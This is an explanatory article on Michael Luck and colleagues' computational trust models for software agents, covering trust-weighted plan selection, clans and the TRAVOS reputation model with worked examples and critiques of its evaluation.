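# Michael Luck's work on trust and reputation between software agents, including TRAVOS

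## What is computational trust, and how did Luck and Griffiths use it to choose partners?

Computational trust is the study of how a program can decide which other programs to rely on. The question arises in multi-agent systems, where many agents share an environment. An agent is a program that acts on its own for an owner. One agent may buy computing time for a laboratory while another sells it for a data centre, and their interests conflict over price and perhaps quality. An agent that hands part of a job to another usually cannot inspect the other's code or compel it to deliver. The other agent may be incapable of the work, or may drop it for a better offer. An agent that refuses all help avoids these risks but must do everything itself, and some jobs need two agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes the same tension between people, who would not need to trust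 others if something guaranteed that they would do what was expected of them.

The truster is the agent deciding whether to rely on another agent, the trustee. Trust is the truster's own expectation that the trustee will do what it agreed to do, which most models express as a trust value between 0 and 1. Reputation is what third parties report about the trustee. A truster that has never dealt with a trustee must rely on reputation alone, and the third parties may be mistaken or lying. Luck, Munroe and colleagues (2004), in *Trust and Norms for Interaction*, define trust as the expectation that a partner will cooperate even when it would gain more by defecting, and reputation as a third party's estimate of trustworthiness. They add that trust and reputation operate alongside norms, and that agents' trust in one another matters less where a society enforces strict rules.

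The idea of representing trust as a number comes from two older works. In his essay "Can We Trust Trust?" (1988), the sociologist Diego Gambetta treated trust as a subjective probability, one party's estimate of how likely another is to perform an action that its own choice depends on, made before it can check. Stephen Marsh's doctoral thesis at the University of Stirling, *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (1994), turned trust into a quantity that a program can store and update. Marsh separated general trust in an agent from situational trust, which varies with the circumstances. *And so, to Calculations*, a later account of the model, describes the decision to cooperate as a comparison between how much trust an agent has in a situation and how much it needs.

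Michael Luck, a computer scientist, first wrote on trust in 1999 with Nathan Griffiths, when both were at the University of Warwick. By 2002 Luck had moved to the University of Southampton. That year he published a paper on trusted partners with Griffiths and Mark d'Inverno, and in 2003 he and Griffiths published one on groups called clans. Luke Teacy, Jigar Patel, Nicholas Jennings and Luck introduced TRAVOS in 2006, also at Southampton. Luck and Jennings supervised Teacy's thesis. Luck was at King's College London by 2012, when HABIT, the successor to TRAVOS, appeared.

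### Putting a price on risk

Earlier models of cooperation explained why an agent seeks help with a task it cannot do alone, but they largely left out agents that could manage alone and might still do better with help. In *Cooperative Plan Selection Through Trust* (1999), Griffiths and Luck addressed this gap by making the decision to cooperate part of choosing a plan, which their agents already had to do. The agents follow the belief-desire-intention design, popular at the time, in which a program holds beliefs about the world, adopts goals and picks a ready-made plan for each goal from a library. Some plans contain actions that the agent cannot perform itself, so an agent that picks one of these plans is also choosing to cooperate.

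Every plan gets two ratings. The standard rating is its ordinary cost, such as the summed cost of its actions. The cooperative rating is the risk of depending on other agents. That risk could include what the other agents want and what they think of the agent asking for help, but Griffiths and Luck leave both out because an agent could hardly keep accurate records of either. Each agent instead records only the abilities of the agents it knows and a trust value for each. Risk is the inverse of trust, 1/T, so a trust value of 1 gives a risk of 1 and a value of 0.1 gives a risk of 10.

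Often several agents could perform the same action. Rank them from the most to the least trusted, with trust values T1, T2, T3 and so on, and there are three candidate formulas for the risk of the action:

- 1 / T1, which looks only at the most trusted agent
- 1 / (T1 + T2 + T3 + …), which counts every capable agent equally
- 1 / (T1 + T2/2 + T3/3 + …), which counts each agent for less the further down the ranking it stands

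Griffiths and Luck chose the ranked sum, which divides each agent's trust value by its rank before adding them. Counting only the favourite ignores the chance that it refuses, while the plain sum gives too much weight to lower choices, since the truster will approach its third choice only after two refusals. Griffiths's doctoral thesis, *Motivated Cooperation in Autonomous Agents* (2000), restates the model at length and gives an example with trust values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. The ranked sum gives 1 / (0.9 + 0.25 + 0.1) = 0.8, compared with 1.11 for the favourite alone and 0.59 for the plain sum.

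Oddly, the ranked sum gives ten agents with a trust value of 0.3 each a risk of 1.14, about the same as a single agent with a value of 0.9. Having ten agents to ask makes it more likely that one will agree, but it doesn't make that agent, whose trust value is still 0.3, any more likely to finish the job. The formula doesn't distinguish between these two chances.

The cooperative rating C of a plan is the sum of the risks of all its steps that need help. The agent combines C with the standard rating S into an overall score, Q = ws × S + wc × C, and prefers the plan with the lowest score. The weights ws and wc represent the agent's temperament. An agent with a high ws looks for plans with a low standard rating and tolerates the risk, while one with a high wc accepts a higher standard rating to avoid depending on doubtful partners.

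Unfinished plans make this harder. A plan in the library may contain a subgoal that the agent fills in with another plan only when it gets there, so when choosing a plan, the agent doesn't yet know the final cost or the final list of helpers. Working through every possible completion at that point would take too long, so the agent rates its library ahead of time and again when it is idle. It gives each unfinished plan a best-case rating (the score of its best completion) and a mean rating (the average over its completions). When it has to choose, it measures how far apart the candidate plans are on each kind of rating and uses the kind with the wider gap.

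### The warehouse

Griffiths and Luck illustrate the scheme with three agents that move boxes from a delivery area into storage. Agent 1 notices a box and has two plans. In plan 1, which costs 5, agent 1 tags the box and agent 2, the only agent that can push, pushes it into storage. In plan 2, agent 1 tags the box, lifts it and carries it to the standard storage area. If there is room on the floor, agent 1 puts the box down unaided and the plan costs 7. If the floor is full, the box has to go on a shelf, where only agent 3 can put it, and the plan costs 9. Both weights are 1. The costs come from the paper, but the trust values below are illustrative.

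| | Trust of 0.6 in both helpers | Trust in agent 2 falls to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 5 + 1/0.6 = 6.67 | 5 + 1/0.3 = 8.33 |
| Plan 2, floor | 7 | 7 |
| Plan 2, shelf | 9 + 1/0.6 = 10.67 | 10.67 |
| Plan 2, mean | 8.83 | 8.83 |
| Gap between best-case ratings | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Gap between mean ratings | 2.17 | 0.50 |
| Choice | Plan 1, on the mean ratings | Plan 2, on the best-case ratings |

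As intended, agent 1 switches from plan 1, which depends on agent 2, to plan 2 when its trust in agent 2 drops below about 0.34. But with trust at 0.3, plan 1 still has the better mean rating, 8.33 against 8.83. Agent 1 chooses plan 2 only because the wider gap is now between the best-case ratings, so it acts as if there will be room on the floor. Griffiths and Luck justify the rule only by remarking that an agent should maximise its advantage.

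In the thesis, the same rule leads to the opposite choice. An agent can have a large box moved by one strong helper or by two agents lifting together, and its trust value for the strong helper drops from 0.52 to 0.1. The strong helper's plan still has the better best-case rating, 30.0 against 33.53, where lower is better. But its mean rating is worse, and the agent chooses the two-agent plan because the mean ratings differ by more than the best-case ratings.

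A more basic problem is that the score adds two quantities with no common unit. If the warehouse had counted effort in units half the size, the same plans would cost 10, 14 and 18. With trust in agent 2 at 0.3, plan 1 would then score 13.33 and plan 2 would score 14 or 19.67, so agent 1 would pick plan 1 after all, even though the boxes and helpers were the same. The weights could correct for this, but Luck and Griffiths give no method for setting them and say only that the best values depend on the environment. They also describe their trust numbers as merely comparative and without meaning in themselves, which is hard to reconcile with adding the inverses of those numbers to costs.

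No experiment shows whether the scheme helps. The 1999 paper goes no further than the warehouse example. For his thesis, Griffiths built a testbed and ran scenarios with up to 30 plans and 30 agents, mainly to demonstrate that the system worked. In the thesis, he acknowledges the weakness of rating plans in advance, which is that an agent that has just become unreliable still looks safe until the next reassessment.

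### Choosing partners and revising trust

The 1999 model covers how an agent chooses a plan, but not how it chooses whom to ask for help. Griffiths, Luck and d'Inverno (2002) addressed that choice in *Annotating Cooperative Plans with Trusted Agents*. The agent goes through its chosen plan and labels each step that needs help with the names of the most trusted agents able to perform it. It excludes any agent whose trust value is below a minimum, and if that leaves nobody for a step, the attempt fails. The minimum is lower for important goals, because trying with a doubtful partner may be better than not trying.

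An agent may name one potential partner for each step, or several in case some refuse. Griffiths and colleagues point out that agents that agree to help and are then told they aren't needed have kept themselves available for nothing, so they trust the requesting agent less. If it later needs one of them in particular, that agent may decline. Griffiths and colleagues therefore reserve naming several partners for goals above a set importance.

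After each joint task the agents revise their trust values. The size of the revision depends on whether an agent is an optimist or a pessimist, a distinction taken from Marsh. An optimist starts with high trust in strangers, raises it a lot after a success and lowers it a little after a failure. A pessimist starts with low trust, raises it a little after a success and lowers it a lot after a failure. In the simplest version, two numbers describe an agent's disposition: the proportions by which it raises trust after a success and lowers it after a failure. For example, an optimist might start at 0.7, raising trust by 10 per cent after a success and lowering it by 5 per cent after a failure, while a pessimist starts at 0.4, raising trust by 5 per cent and lowering it by 10 per cent. If both see the same trustee succeed three times and fail once, the optimist ends at 0.89 and the pessimist at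 0.42.

Proportional updating changes trust by a percentage of its current value, so very low trust barely changes. Griffiths concedes in the thesis that an extremely distrusted agent cannot regain trust, even if its failures came from a temporary fault that has since been repaired. A later paper by Griffiths (2003), *Supporting Cooperation Through Clans*, solves this problem by letting trust drift back towards its starting value over time, so that the effects of both old successes and old failures fade.

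An agent also keeps only one trust value for each trustee, whatever the task. A trustee may be good at extracting product information from a database but poor at judging which product is the best value. Marsh's situational trust was meant to capture such differences, but Griffiths and colleagues leave it out because of the computation it requires.

### Clans

All this cooperation happens one task at a time. An agent asks for help when one of its goals requires it, and the agents it asks decide based on their own aims at that moment. Griffiths and Luck (2003), in *Coalition Formation through Motivation and Trust*, point out that two agents may have similar aims over a longer period but never at the same moment, so each turns the other down and both end up worse off. They propose the clan, a medium-term group of agents that trust one another and have similar aims.

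What an agent wants has a technical form in this work. A motivation is a standing high-level desire whose intensity rises and falls with circumstances. When the intensity passes a threshold, the motivation generates goals, and the agent values a goal, or a request from somebody else, by how far it would bring the intensity down again. Any one of four conditions prompts an agent to try to form a clan:

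- It often fails to find partners for its plans, and requests that it turned down earlier would be worth accepting now. This is a stand-in for missed opportunities, which no agent can measure directly.
- A large share of its recent candidate plans need partners, so it keeps having to search through every agent it knows.
- It trusts few agents or has little experience behind its trust values, yet knows some agents that it trusts on good evidence.
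- Too many of its joint plans collapse during execution.

The agent then invites the most trusted agents it knows. Each invitation lists the inviter's most frequently pursued goals so that the recipient can judge whether they have enough in common. This reveals private information, but Griffiths and Luck accept that because their agents cannot negotiate and the list gives recipients an incentive to accept. In the published procedure, a recipient accepts if one of the four conditions also holds for it or if it values the listed goals highly enough. (According to the accompanying text, both must be true.) Although the model is built around trust, the procedure has no step in which the recipient checks whether it trusts the inviter. Griffiths added one a few months later.

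Self-interested agents in a clan would go on refusing each other's requests unless membership gave them a reason to help. Griffiths and Luck therefore give every agent an extra motivation, kinship, which it satisfies by helping a fellow member. An agent weighs kinship against its other motivations when it decides whether to accept a request or abandon a commitment. Griffiths and Luck acknowledge the objection that this assumes benevolence. They reply that agents join for selfish reasons, and need kinship only because they lack the information and time to work out the future benefit of helping their clan. An agent leaves when its aims have changed so much that membership no longer benefits it, or when it comes to distrust the other members.

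This time Griffiths and Luck ran a simulation. They gave agents random abilities, goals, plans, motivations and reliability, and compared runs with weak, medium and strong kinship against runs without clans. Failed interactions fell as kinship grew stronger. Strong kinship produced clearly more successful interactions than having no clans, but weak kinship produced fewer. Griffiths and Luck attributed this to the time agents spent reasoning about clans instead of acting. Part of the fall in failures under weak kinship therefore came from agents attempting less.

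The result for strong kinship is better supported, though the simulation's design partly guarantees it. Kinship is by definition a reason to accept requests and keep commitments, and agents with more of it accepted more requests and broke fewer commitments. The simulation also shows that the gain can outweigh the extra reasoning required. It does not test the claim about scale, because no agent could enter or leave during a run. Clans also help newcomers least. A new agent has no history with anyone, so it cannot tell which clan would be safe or useful to join, and must first gain experience without a clan's help.

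Reports from established agents could spare it much of that. Clan members can ask each other who has a certain skill, but they do not share trust values. Griffiths and Luck considered Marsh's suggestion of dividing the trust scale into bands and exchanging those, but Marsh had already found problems with it. They left reputation to future work because a trust value depends on the disposition of the agent that holds it as well as on the trustee's conduct, so values from different agents are not comparable. The optimist's 0.89 and the pessimist's 0.42 come from the same four interactions, but an agent that received both figures could not tell. A count of the outcomes, three successes and one failure, would have meant the same to every agent, and agents in TRAVOS exchange counts of this kind.

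## How does TRAVOS decide whom to believe?

TRAVOS (Trust and Reputation model for Agent-based Virtual OrganisationS) lets a truster combine its own experience with other agents' counts of successes and failures, after checking how far it should believe those counts. Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006) designed it for the Grid, an effort to let organisations share computing resources. Here, a virtual organisation is a group of agents with different owners that forms to provide a service none of them could provide alone.

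TRAVOS supplied the trust component of CONOISE-G, a project of the universities of Southampton, Aberdeen and Cardiff with the telecoms company BT. Patel, Teacy and colleagues illustrate the project in *Agent-Based Virtual Organisations for the Grid* with Lucy, a visitor to the 2012 Olympics who wants news, video clips, event tickets and text messaging on her handheld computer. An agent acting for her finds suitable providers and invites bids. The trust component rates the bidders, and another agent picks the best combination on price, quality and trust. One of the five providers in the example advertises tickets it doesn't have. If a provider breaks its contract, Lucy's agent records a failure against it and looks for a replacement.

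Teacy and colleagues set three requirements for a trust model in this setting. It must produce a trust value for any trustee, even one the truster has never dealt with. It must measure how much confidence to place in that value. And it must not assume that other agents' reports are accurate, or even based on real experience.

### Counting successes and failures

TRAVOS records an interaction as a success if the trustee fulfilled its contract and as a failure if it did not. Teacy and colleagues concede that this is a simplification, and *Explaining Reputation Assessments* (Nunes, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) lists it as a limitation of the model. Sometimes, though, two outcomes are enough. Teacy's doctoral thesis, *Agent-Based Trust and Reputation in the Context of Inaccurate Information Sources* (2006), gives the example of a caller with 50 pence to spend. If he is ringing an old friend,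 he values every extra minute, but if he is ordering a pizza, he only needs the call to last long enough to place the order.

The model assumes that each trustee has a fixed probability of success, which the truster cannot observe directly. The truster represents what it knows about that probability with a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 that is higher where a value is more plausible. Two parameters, α and β, set the shape of the curve. Its height at a value x is proportional to x^(α−1) × (1−x)^(β−1). The truster calculates:

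- α = successes + 1
- β = failures + 1
- trust value = α / (α + β), the mean of the curve

The 1 added to each count is the prior, which represents what the truster assumes before it has any evidence. With no interactions, α and β are both 1, the curve is flat and the trust value is 0.5. After three successes and one failure, the trust value is 4/6, or about 0.67, whatever the truster's disposition.

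Teacy shows that the two counts contain everything in the record that bears on the trustee's success rate, and that no shorter summary does. This holds only if the rate never changes. Ten successes followed by ten failures produce the same counts as ten of each in random order, and so the same trust value of 0.5, although in the first case the trustee may have stopped working. Teacy and colleagues call the assumption of unchanging behaviour unsafe in many cases and leave removing it to future work.

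The model also measures confidence, because a trust value of 0.5 could come from no interactions or from a thousand. The truster picks a margin of error, ε, and calculates what share of the area under the curve lies within ε of the trust value. This share is the confidence, which is the probability, given the evidence, that the trustee's true success rate is within ε of the trust value. More evidence usually makes the curve narrower and the confidence higher.

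In Teacy's example, an agent needs a web content provider and has dealt with three candidates. The margin is 0.2.

| Provider | Successes | Failures | Trust value | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 14 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| C | 18 | 11 | 0.61 | 0.98 |

Provider B has the highest trust value, but that value is based on only three interactions. The agent requires a confidence of 0.95, so it asks other agents about B and relies on its own records for A and C.

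Confidence determines whether the truster asks for reports, but it does not affect the subsequent decision to interact. Teacy and colleagues wanted it to determine how strongly a trust value influences that decision, but the formula Teacy derives for the expected benefit of an interaction contains only the trust value and what a success and a failure are worth to the truster.

### Adding other agents' reports

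A truster asks for reports only when its confidence is below the minimum it has set. If it already has plenty of its own experience, it would gain little from them and would risk being misled. In CONOISE-G it can ask individual agents or a reputation broker, which adds up the counts of all the agents in a department or company. Asking a broker takes fewer messages, but the truster can judge only the accuracy of the whole group. Teacy warns against also asking an agent that reports to the same broker, because that agent's experience would count twice.

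If the truster believes every report, combining them is simple. It adds all the reported successes to its own, does the same with the failures, and then adds 1 to each total to get α and β. The result is exactly what it would have calculated had it observed all those interactions itself, provided that two conditions hold:

- The trustee behaves in the same way towards the truster and the sources.
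- The sources report their experience accurately and truthfully.

The sources must also use the same standard of success as the truster, and their reports must be independent. Teacy and colleagues list two other conditions, that a trustee treats everyone alike and that sources report truthfully, but don't expect them to hold in general. A trustee may give its best resources to a favoured customer, whose honest report then leads others to expect too much. A source may falsely praise a partner or disparage a competitor.

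The 2006 article states that the combined distribution has a greater variance than any of its components, and takes this as a sign of greater confidence. In the article's example, the variance actually falls, and Teacy's thesis changes "greater" to "less". Even the corrected claim doesn't always hold, because conflicting reports can leave the truster less confident than before it asked. For example, a truster that has seen 19 successes and no failures has a distribution with a standard deviation of 0.045, and adding a report of nine failures raises that to 0.085.

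The other slip is in a figure in *Coping with Inaccurate Reputation Sources* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2005), which combines three agents' distributions by adding their parameters directly, giving α = 13 + 2 + 4 = 19 and β = 10 + 5 + 5 = 20. Each parameter already includes the 1 from the prior, so this sum counts the prior three times. Counting it once gives α = 17 and β = 18. The difference hardly matters here, but it would with many sources. Twenty sources with no experience at all would add 20 imaginary successes and 20 imaginary failures, enough to give the truster a confidence of about 0.99 at a margin of 0.2. The model's equations are correct because they add the counts first and then apply the prior once.

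The web-content example shows what happens when a truster believes every source. Three sources report on provider B: the first gives 15 successes and 46 failures, the second 4 and 1, and the third 3 and 0. Together they reduce B's trust value from 0.80 to 0.32, and the truster chooses C. But the first source, which supplied 61 of the 69 reported cases, is a competitor of B.

### Checking a source against its record

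TRAVOS looks for bad reports by comparing each source's past reports with what the truster later experienced. An earlier model, the extended Beta Reputation System, instead ignores reports that are far from the majority view. With TRAVOS, the truster doesn't need to know why a report was wrong. The method discounts reports from liars and from honest sources that trustees treat better than they treat the truster, because both mislead the truster.

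The difficulty is that a source may never make exactly the same report twice. Teacy and colleagues therefore divide the scale from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, or bins, and treat reports in the same bin as alike. Their illustration has five bins: 0 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.4 and so on. When a new report arrives, the truster does the following:

1. It calculates the mean of the beta distribution for the reported counts and finds the bin that contains it.
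2. It looks up the source's earlier reports in that bin, whichever trustees they concerned, and counts the successes and failures it experienced itself after receiving them.
3. It builds a second beta distribution from those outcomes, adding 1 to each count as usual.
4. It measures how much of the area under this second curve lies inside the bin. That share is the source accuracy, ρ.

If about 70 per cent of interactions succeeded after a source reported a value around 0.7, most of the curve lies between 0.6 and 0.8 and ρ is high. If most of those interactions failed, very little of the curve lies there and ρ is close to 0. If the source has no earlier reports in the bin, the curve is flat, so a fifth of it lies in each bin and ρ is 0.2.

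In the example, the competitor's report has a mean of 0.25. After the competitor's earlier reports in the 0.2 to 0.4 bin, the agent had 11 successful interactions and 4 failures, so providers that the competitor had described as poor turned out to be fairly good. The competitor's ρ for this report is 0.0049.

The agent could learn this only because it dealt with providers after the competitor had criticised them. A truster that heeds bad reports and avoids the provider gets no outcomes to compare with them, so false criticism is harder to detect than false praise. The truster also keeps a separate record for each bin, so a source with a long history of accurate favourable reports still has a ρ of 0.2 for its first unfavourable one.

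### Discounting the report

The truster then reduces the report's weight according to ρ. It could simply multiply the reported counts by ρ, but a source can claim any number of interactions. Teacy and colleagues illustrate the danger with a table of combined distributions:

| Evidence | α | β | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing evidence | 540 | 280 | 0.659 |
| Report of moderate size | 200 | 200 | 0.500 |
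| Huge report | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.500 |
| Existing evidence and moderate report | 740 | 480 | 0.607 |
| Existing evidence and huge report | 5,540 | 5,280 | 0.512 |

The two reports have the same mean, but the much larger one almost completely outweighs the existing evidence. Multiplying its number of cases by a ρ of 0.2 would still leave about 2,000, more than twice as many as the truster already had.

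TRAVOS instead changes the mean and standard deviation of the report's distribution, moving both towards those of the flat distribution, 0.5 and 0.289:

- adjusted mean = 0.5 + ρ × (reported mean − 0.5)
- adjusted standard deviation = 0.289 + ρ × (reported standard deviation − 0.289)

If ρ is 1, the report stays as it was, and if ρ is 0, it becomes the flat distribution, which carries no information. For values in between, the truster finds the α and β that give the adjusted mean M and adjusted standard deviation S. Their sum is M(1 − M)/S² − 1, and α is M times that sum. The truster then subtracts 1 from each parameter to turn them back into counts, which are usually fractional, and adds these to its own.

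Suppose, as an illustration that is not in the papers, that a source reports 80 successes and 20 failures. The mean is 81/102, or 0.794, so the report belongs in the 0.6 to 0.8 bin. The standard deviation is 0.040. Its weight depends on what happened after the source's earlier reports in that bin:

| Outcomes after similar reports | ρ | Adjusted mean | The 100 reported cases count as |
|---|---|---|---|
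| None yet | 0.20 | 0.56 | 1.3 |
| 14 successes, 6 failures | 0.69 | 0.70 | 12 |
| 3 successes, 7 failures | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.16 |

TRAVOS gives a stranger's report of 100 interactions little more weight than one interaction of the truster's own. Even if the source has a good record over 20 interactions, TRAVOS discounts the same report by almost nine-tenths. A source also gains little by inflating its numbers. When the estimated probability that a source is accurate (ρ) is 0.69, a report of 8 successes and 2 failures counts as 4.4 interactions, while one of 8,000 successes and 2,000 failures counts as about 21. This makes the method hard to exploit, but TRAVOS discounts an honest source with thousands of real observations just as heavily.

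Moving the mean towards 0.5 also changes the proportion of successes. The stranger's report of 80 successes and 20 failures becomes 0.85 of a success and 0.46 of a failure, a success rate of 65 per cent instead of 80. Teacy and colleagues adjust the mean so that a truster with no other information doesn't simply accept what an unreliable source reports. The drawback is that favourable reports from partly trusted sources add failures that nobody observed.

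In the web-content example, discounting works as intended. It shrinks the competitor's 61 cases to 0.02 of a case, while the other two sources keep 3.3 of their 5 cases and 2.2 of their 3. B's trust value rises to 0.74, and the agent chooses B after all. Teacy omits the agent's own three successes from both calculations. Including them, as the model requires, gives B a trust value of 0.35 without discounting and 0.82 with it, so the choices stay the same. The text describes the final step as summing the adjusted α and β values, but this gives the published 0.74 only if the prior is counted once.

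The competitor's unfavourable reports tended to precede successes, so the agent might have treated a new one as weak evidence of another success. TRAVOS cannot use this pattern and can only ignore such a source, whereas its successor, HABIT, is designed to learn from consistent liars.

### Where the bins mislead

The accuracy check depends on where the bins begin and end. Suppose an honest source reports on trustees that succeed 70 per cent of the time, which is in the middle of a bin. After 70 successes and 30 failures, ρ is about 0.97, and a report with the same counts counts as roughly 75 cases instead of 100. If the trustees instead succeed 80 per cent of the time, they fall on the boundary between two bins. After 80 successes and 20 failures, nearly half the curve lies beyond the boundary, so ρ is about 0.54. The source's report of 80 successes and 20 failures then counts as only six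 cases, although it matches the truster's experience exactly.

Further experience doesn't solve this. The curve narrows but stays centred near the boundary, and how much of it lies on either side depends on chance. When half of it lies inside the bin, an honest report counts as no more than about eight cases, however many interactions the source has observed.

A tiny change in a report can also move it into another bin. In the earlier illustration, the source with a record of 14 successes and 6 failures reported 80 successes in 100, which counted as 12 cases. If it had reported 81, the mean would have been 0.804, which falls in the next bin up. If the truster had no record for that bin, the report would have counted as 1.3 cases. In Teacy's example, the report of three successes and no failures is borderline, with a mean of exactly 0.8. The calculation puts it in the lower bin, where ρ is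 0.74, so it counts as 2.2 cases. In the upper bin, ρ would have been about 0.09 and the report would have counted as 0.2 of a case.

Because of the bins, a source with a large error can get a higher ρ than one with a small error. Suppose a source reports 0.61 for trustees that succeed 79 per cent of the time with the truster. Both figures are in the same bin, so with enough outcomes ρ approaches 1 despite an error of 0.18. If a source reports 0.79 when the true figure is 0.81, the error is only 0.02, but ρ ends up near 0 because the figures are in different bins.

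Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out, because each bin pools outcomes from different trustees. A source might report 0.7 for every trustee when half of them always succeed and the other half succeed 40 per cent of the time. If the truster deals with both kinds equally often, it sees successes 70 per cent of the time and concludes that the source is accurate, even though every report was wrong by 0.3. So ρ measures only whether a source's reports are right on average, which is not enough for a truster that has to choose between individual trustees.

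Narrower bins would reduce the tolerance for error, but they would create more boundaries and leave fewer past reports in each bin. They would also make the truster more suspicious of strangers, because the starting value of ρ is 1 divided by the number of bins. The stranger's report of 80 successes and 20 failures would count as 5.5 cases with two bins, but as 0.6 of a case with ten. Teacy and colleagues acknowledge the effect on tolerance but give no method for choosing the number of bins.

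Wang, Hang and Singh (2014), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*, object that the number of bins must be tuned by hand and that the accuracy measure performs poorly when there are many transactions. They describe TRAVOS as dividing up the distribution of the report, but it divides up the distribution of the truster's later outcomes. Their objection about large numbers still applies in a different form. As outcomes accumulate, this distribution narrows until almost all of it lies on one side of a bin boundary, and ρ moves towards 0 or 1 depending on the bin, largely regardless of the size of the error.

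## How well does TRAVOS work, and where does it fail?

Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS in a simulated marketplace, where one agent, the consumer, had to estimate the reliability of 101 providers. The providers' true success rates ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Twenty reputation sources reported on the providers, and they came in three types:

- Accurate sources reported their successes and failures unchanged.
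- Noisy sources added a random error, averaging zero, to the success rate they had observed.
- Lying sources inverted the rate, so a provider that succeeded 90 per cent of the time appeared to succeed 10 per cent of the time.

In some experiments all 20 sources were of one type, and in others half were accurate and the other half were either noisy or lying. Teacy and colleagues cleared every agent's history before each run and averaged the results over 50 runs per condition. They measured estimation error, the average gap between the consumer's trust values and the true success rates. A consumer that guesses 0.5 for every provider has an error of about 0.25, while one that fully believes lying sources has an error of about 0.5.

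### TRAVOS against the Beta Reputation System

The rival model was the Beta Reputation System (BRS), which uses the same beta distributions. The original version, published by Jøsang and Ismail in 2002, is a central service that adds up users' ratings and has no defence against false ones. Whitby, Jøsang and Indulska added a filter in 2004. *Reputation assessment* (Taylor, Barakat and colleagues, 2018) describes how the filter combines all the reports on a trustee, removes those far from the combined value, and repeats the process with the rest. The filter needs no history with the sources, but it works only if most of them are right.

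BRS does not distinguish an agent's own experience from other agents' reports, so to make the comparison fair, Teacy and colleagues gave the consumer no experience of the providers it was rating. They varied only how many past interactions, from 0 to 200, the consumer could use to check each source.

When some or all of the sources lied, TRAVOS matched or beat BRS. Its error fell as the consumer gained experience of the sources, while BRS's error stayed the same because BRS does not learn from past reports. With half the sources lying, both models did better than the constant guess. Adding up equal numbers of true and inverted reports would not have done so, because it gives about 0.5 for every provider. Teacy and colleagues plot the errors as curves without stating their values.

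BRS had a small but statistically significant lead over TRAVOS when all the sources were noisy and the consumer had fewer than 10 past interactions with each. Teacy and colleagues suggest that this was because the noise averaged out to zero, so the majority view was about right and BRS could safely drop the reports furthest from it. TRAVOS caught up as it learned which reports to avoid.

When all the sources lied, both models did worse than the constant guess, though TRAVOS did less badly. TRAVOS discounts each report, but many discounted reports still add up. Suppose 20 liars each report 10 successes and 90 failures for a provider that succeeds 90 per cent of the time. With five bins and no history, each report counts as 1.3 interactions. Together they count as 27, which lowers the trust value to 0.32, further from the truth than a guess of 0.5. More experience of the sources can only partly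 solve this, because once the consumer ignores all 20 liars, it has no information left and its trust value returns to 0.5.

### When asking for reports makes things worse

In a second experiment, Teacy and colleagues compared estimates based on the consumer's own experience of the providers, on reports alone, and on both together. They always used 10 past interactions to check each source.

Direct experience quickly becomes hard to improve on. For these providers, the model's formula gives an expected error of 0.25 with no interactions, 0.20 after one and 0.09 after ten. Reports are therefore most useful to a consumer that has had few or no interactions with a provider. For such a consumer, combining reports with direct experience did about as well as using reports alone.

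When half the sources lied, however, the combined estimates were temporarily less accurate than estimates from direct experience alone. This effect disappeared when Teacy and colleagues raised the number of past interactions per source to 20.

Ten interactions are too few partly because TRAVOS keeps a separate record for each bin, so ten interactions spread evenly over five bins leave only two outcomes in each. Suppose a liar has been reporting 0.3 for providers that succeed 70 per cent of the time, and the consumer has seen one success and one failure after those reports. The liar's source accuracy, ρ, is then 0.25, higher than the 0.2 that a stranger gets.

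These results qualify the same paper's claim that TRAVOS discards reports from sources that continually lie, whatever proportion of the reports is inaccurate. The claim holds only after the consumer has enough experience of each source. Until then, a larger share of liars does more damage. The claim also doesn't cover lies small enough to stay within one bin.

### What the simulation leaves out

The liars in the simulation inverted every report. A source that lies only about a partner or a competitor would be much harder for TRAVOS to detect. Suppose a source reports 0.7 for ten providers and is right about nine of them, but the tenth is its partner and succeeds only 10 per cent of the time. A consumer that deals equally with all ten will see successes 64 per cent of the time, which is still in the bin from 0.6 to 0.8. After 100 interactions the source's ρ is about 0.78, and the consumer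 gives the source's false report about its partner as much weight as the honest reports.

Estimation error is also an incomplete measure of success, because agents use trust values to choose partners. If an agent assigns 0.6 to a provider that succeeds 90 per cent of the time and 0.4 to one that succeeds 10 per cent of the time, its error is 0.3 for each, but it picks the better provider. If it assigns 0.52 and 0.48 to providers whose true success rates are 48 and 52 per cent, its error is only 0.04 for each, but it picks the worse one. The simulation had no payoffs, so it does not show whether TRAVOS led to better choices.

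The simulation's conditions also suited TRAVOS. The providers never changed their behaviour, and their success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, as TRAVOS assumes before it has any evidence. The simulation compared TRAVOS only with BRS. Teacy and colleagues mention a method by Yu and Singh that also judges sources by later experience, and say that comparing it with TRAVOS would need further experiments. They state that their results extend to real systems such as peer-to-peer networks, but the simulation provides no direct evidence for this.

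### Tests by other researchers

Other researchers who have since run TRAVOS, or parts of it, in their own simulations were all proposing new models, and their tests tended to feature the problems those models were meant to solve. The results are therefore better evidence of particular weaknesses in TRAVOS than of its overall ranking.

TRAVOS can only give a biased report less weight, whereas *PRep* (Haghpanah and desJardins, 2012) proposes correcting it. Its agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Optimistic sources report some of a trustee's defections as cooperation, and pessimistic sources do the reverse. PRep estimates a source's bias by comparing its report on a trustee with the truster's own experience of that trustee, then reverses that bias in later reports. Suppose a trustee cooperated in 10 rounds out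 of 20 and an optimist reports 40 per cent of defections as cooperation. The optimist will report about 14 rounds of cooperation, and PRep can work back from 14 to 10.

Haghpanah and desJardins compared TRAVOS with PRep over 100 runs, in each of which the truster and ten sources each played 10 rounds with a trustee. About 41 per cent of the sources were unbiased. The average error in estimating the trustee's competence (how reliably it carries out the action it intends) settled at 0.078 for TRAVOS and 0.043 for PRep. The truster's average payoff per round was 2.09 with TRAVOS and 2.26 with PRep, so a 45 per cent lower error raised the payoff by only about 8 per cent.

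Haghpanah and desJardins gave TRAVOS an advantage in this test by supplying the trustee's willingness to honour its commitments, which PRep had to estimate. But the test also favoured PRep, because each source was equally biased about every trustee, which is the pattern PRep is designed to find. The difference in error disappeared when the truster had 30 direct interactions with the trustee, so PRep's advantage is limited to trusters with little experience of their own.

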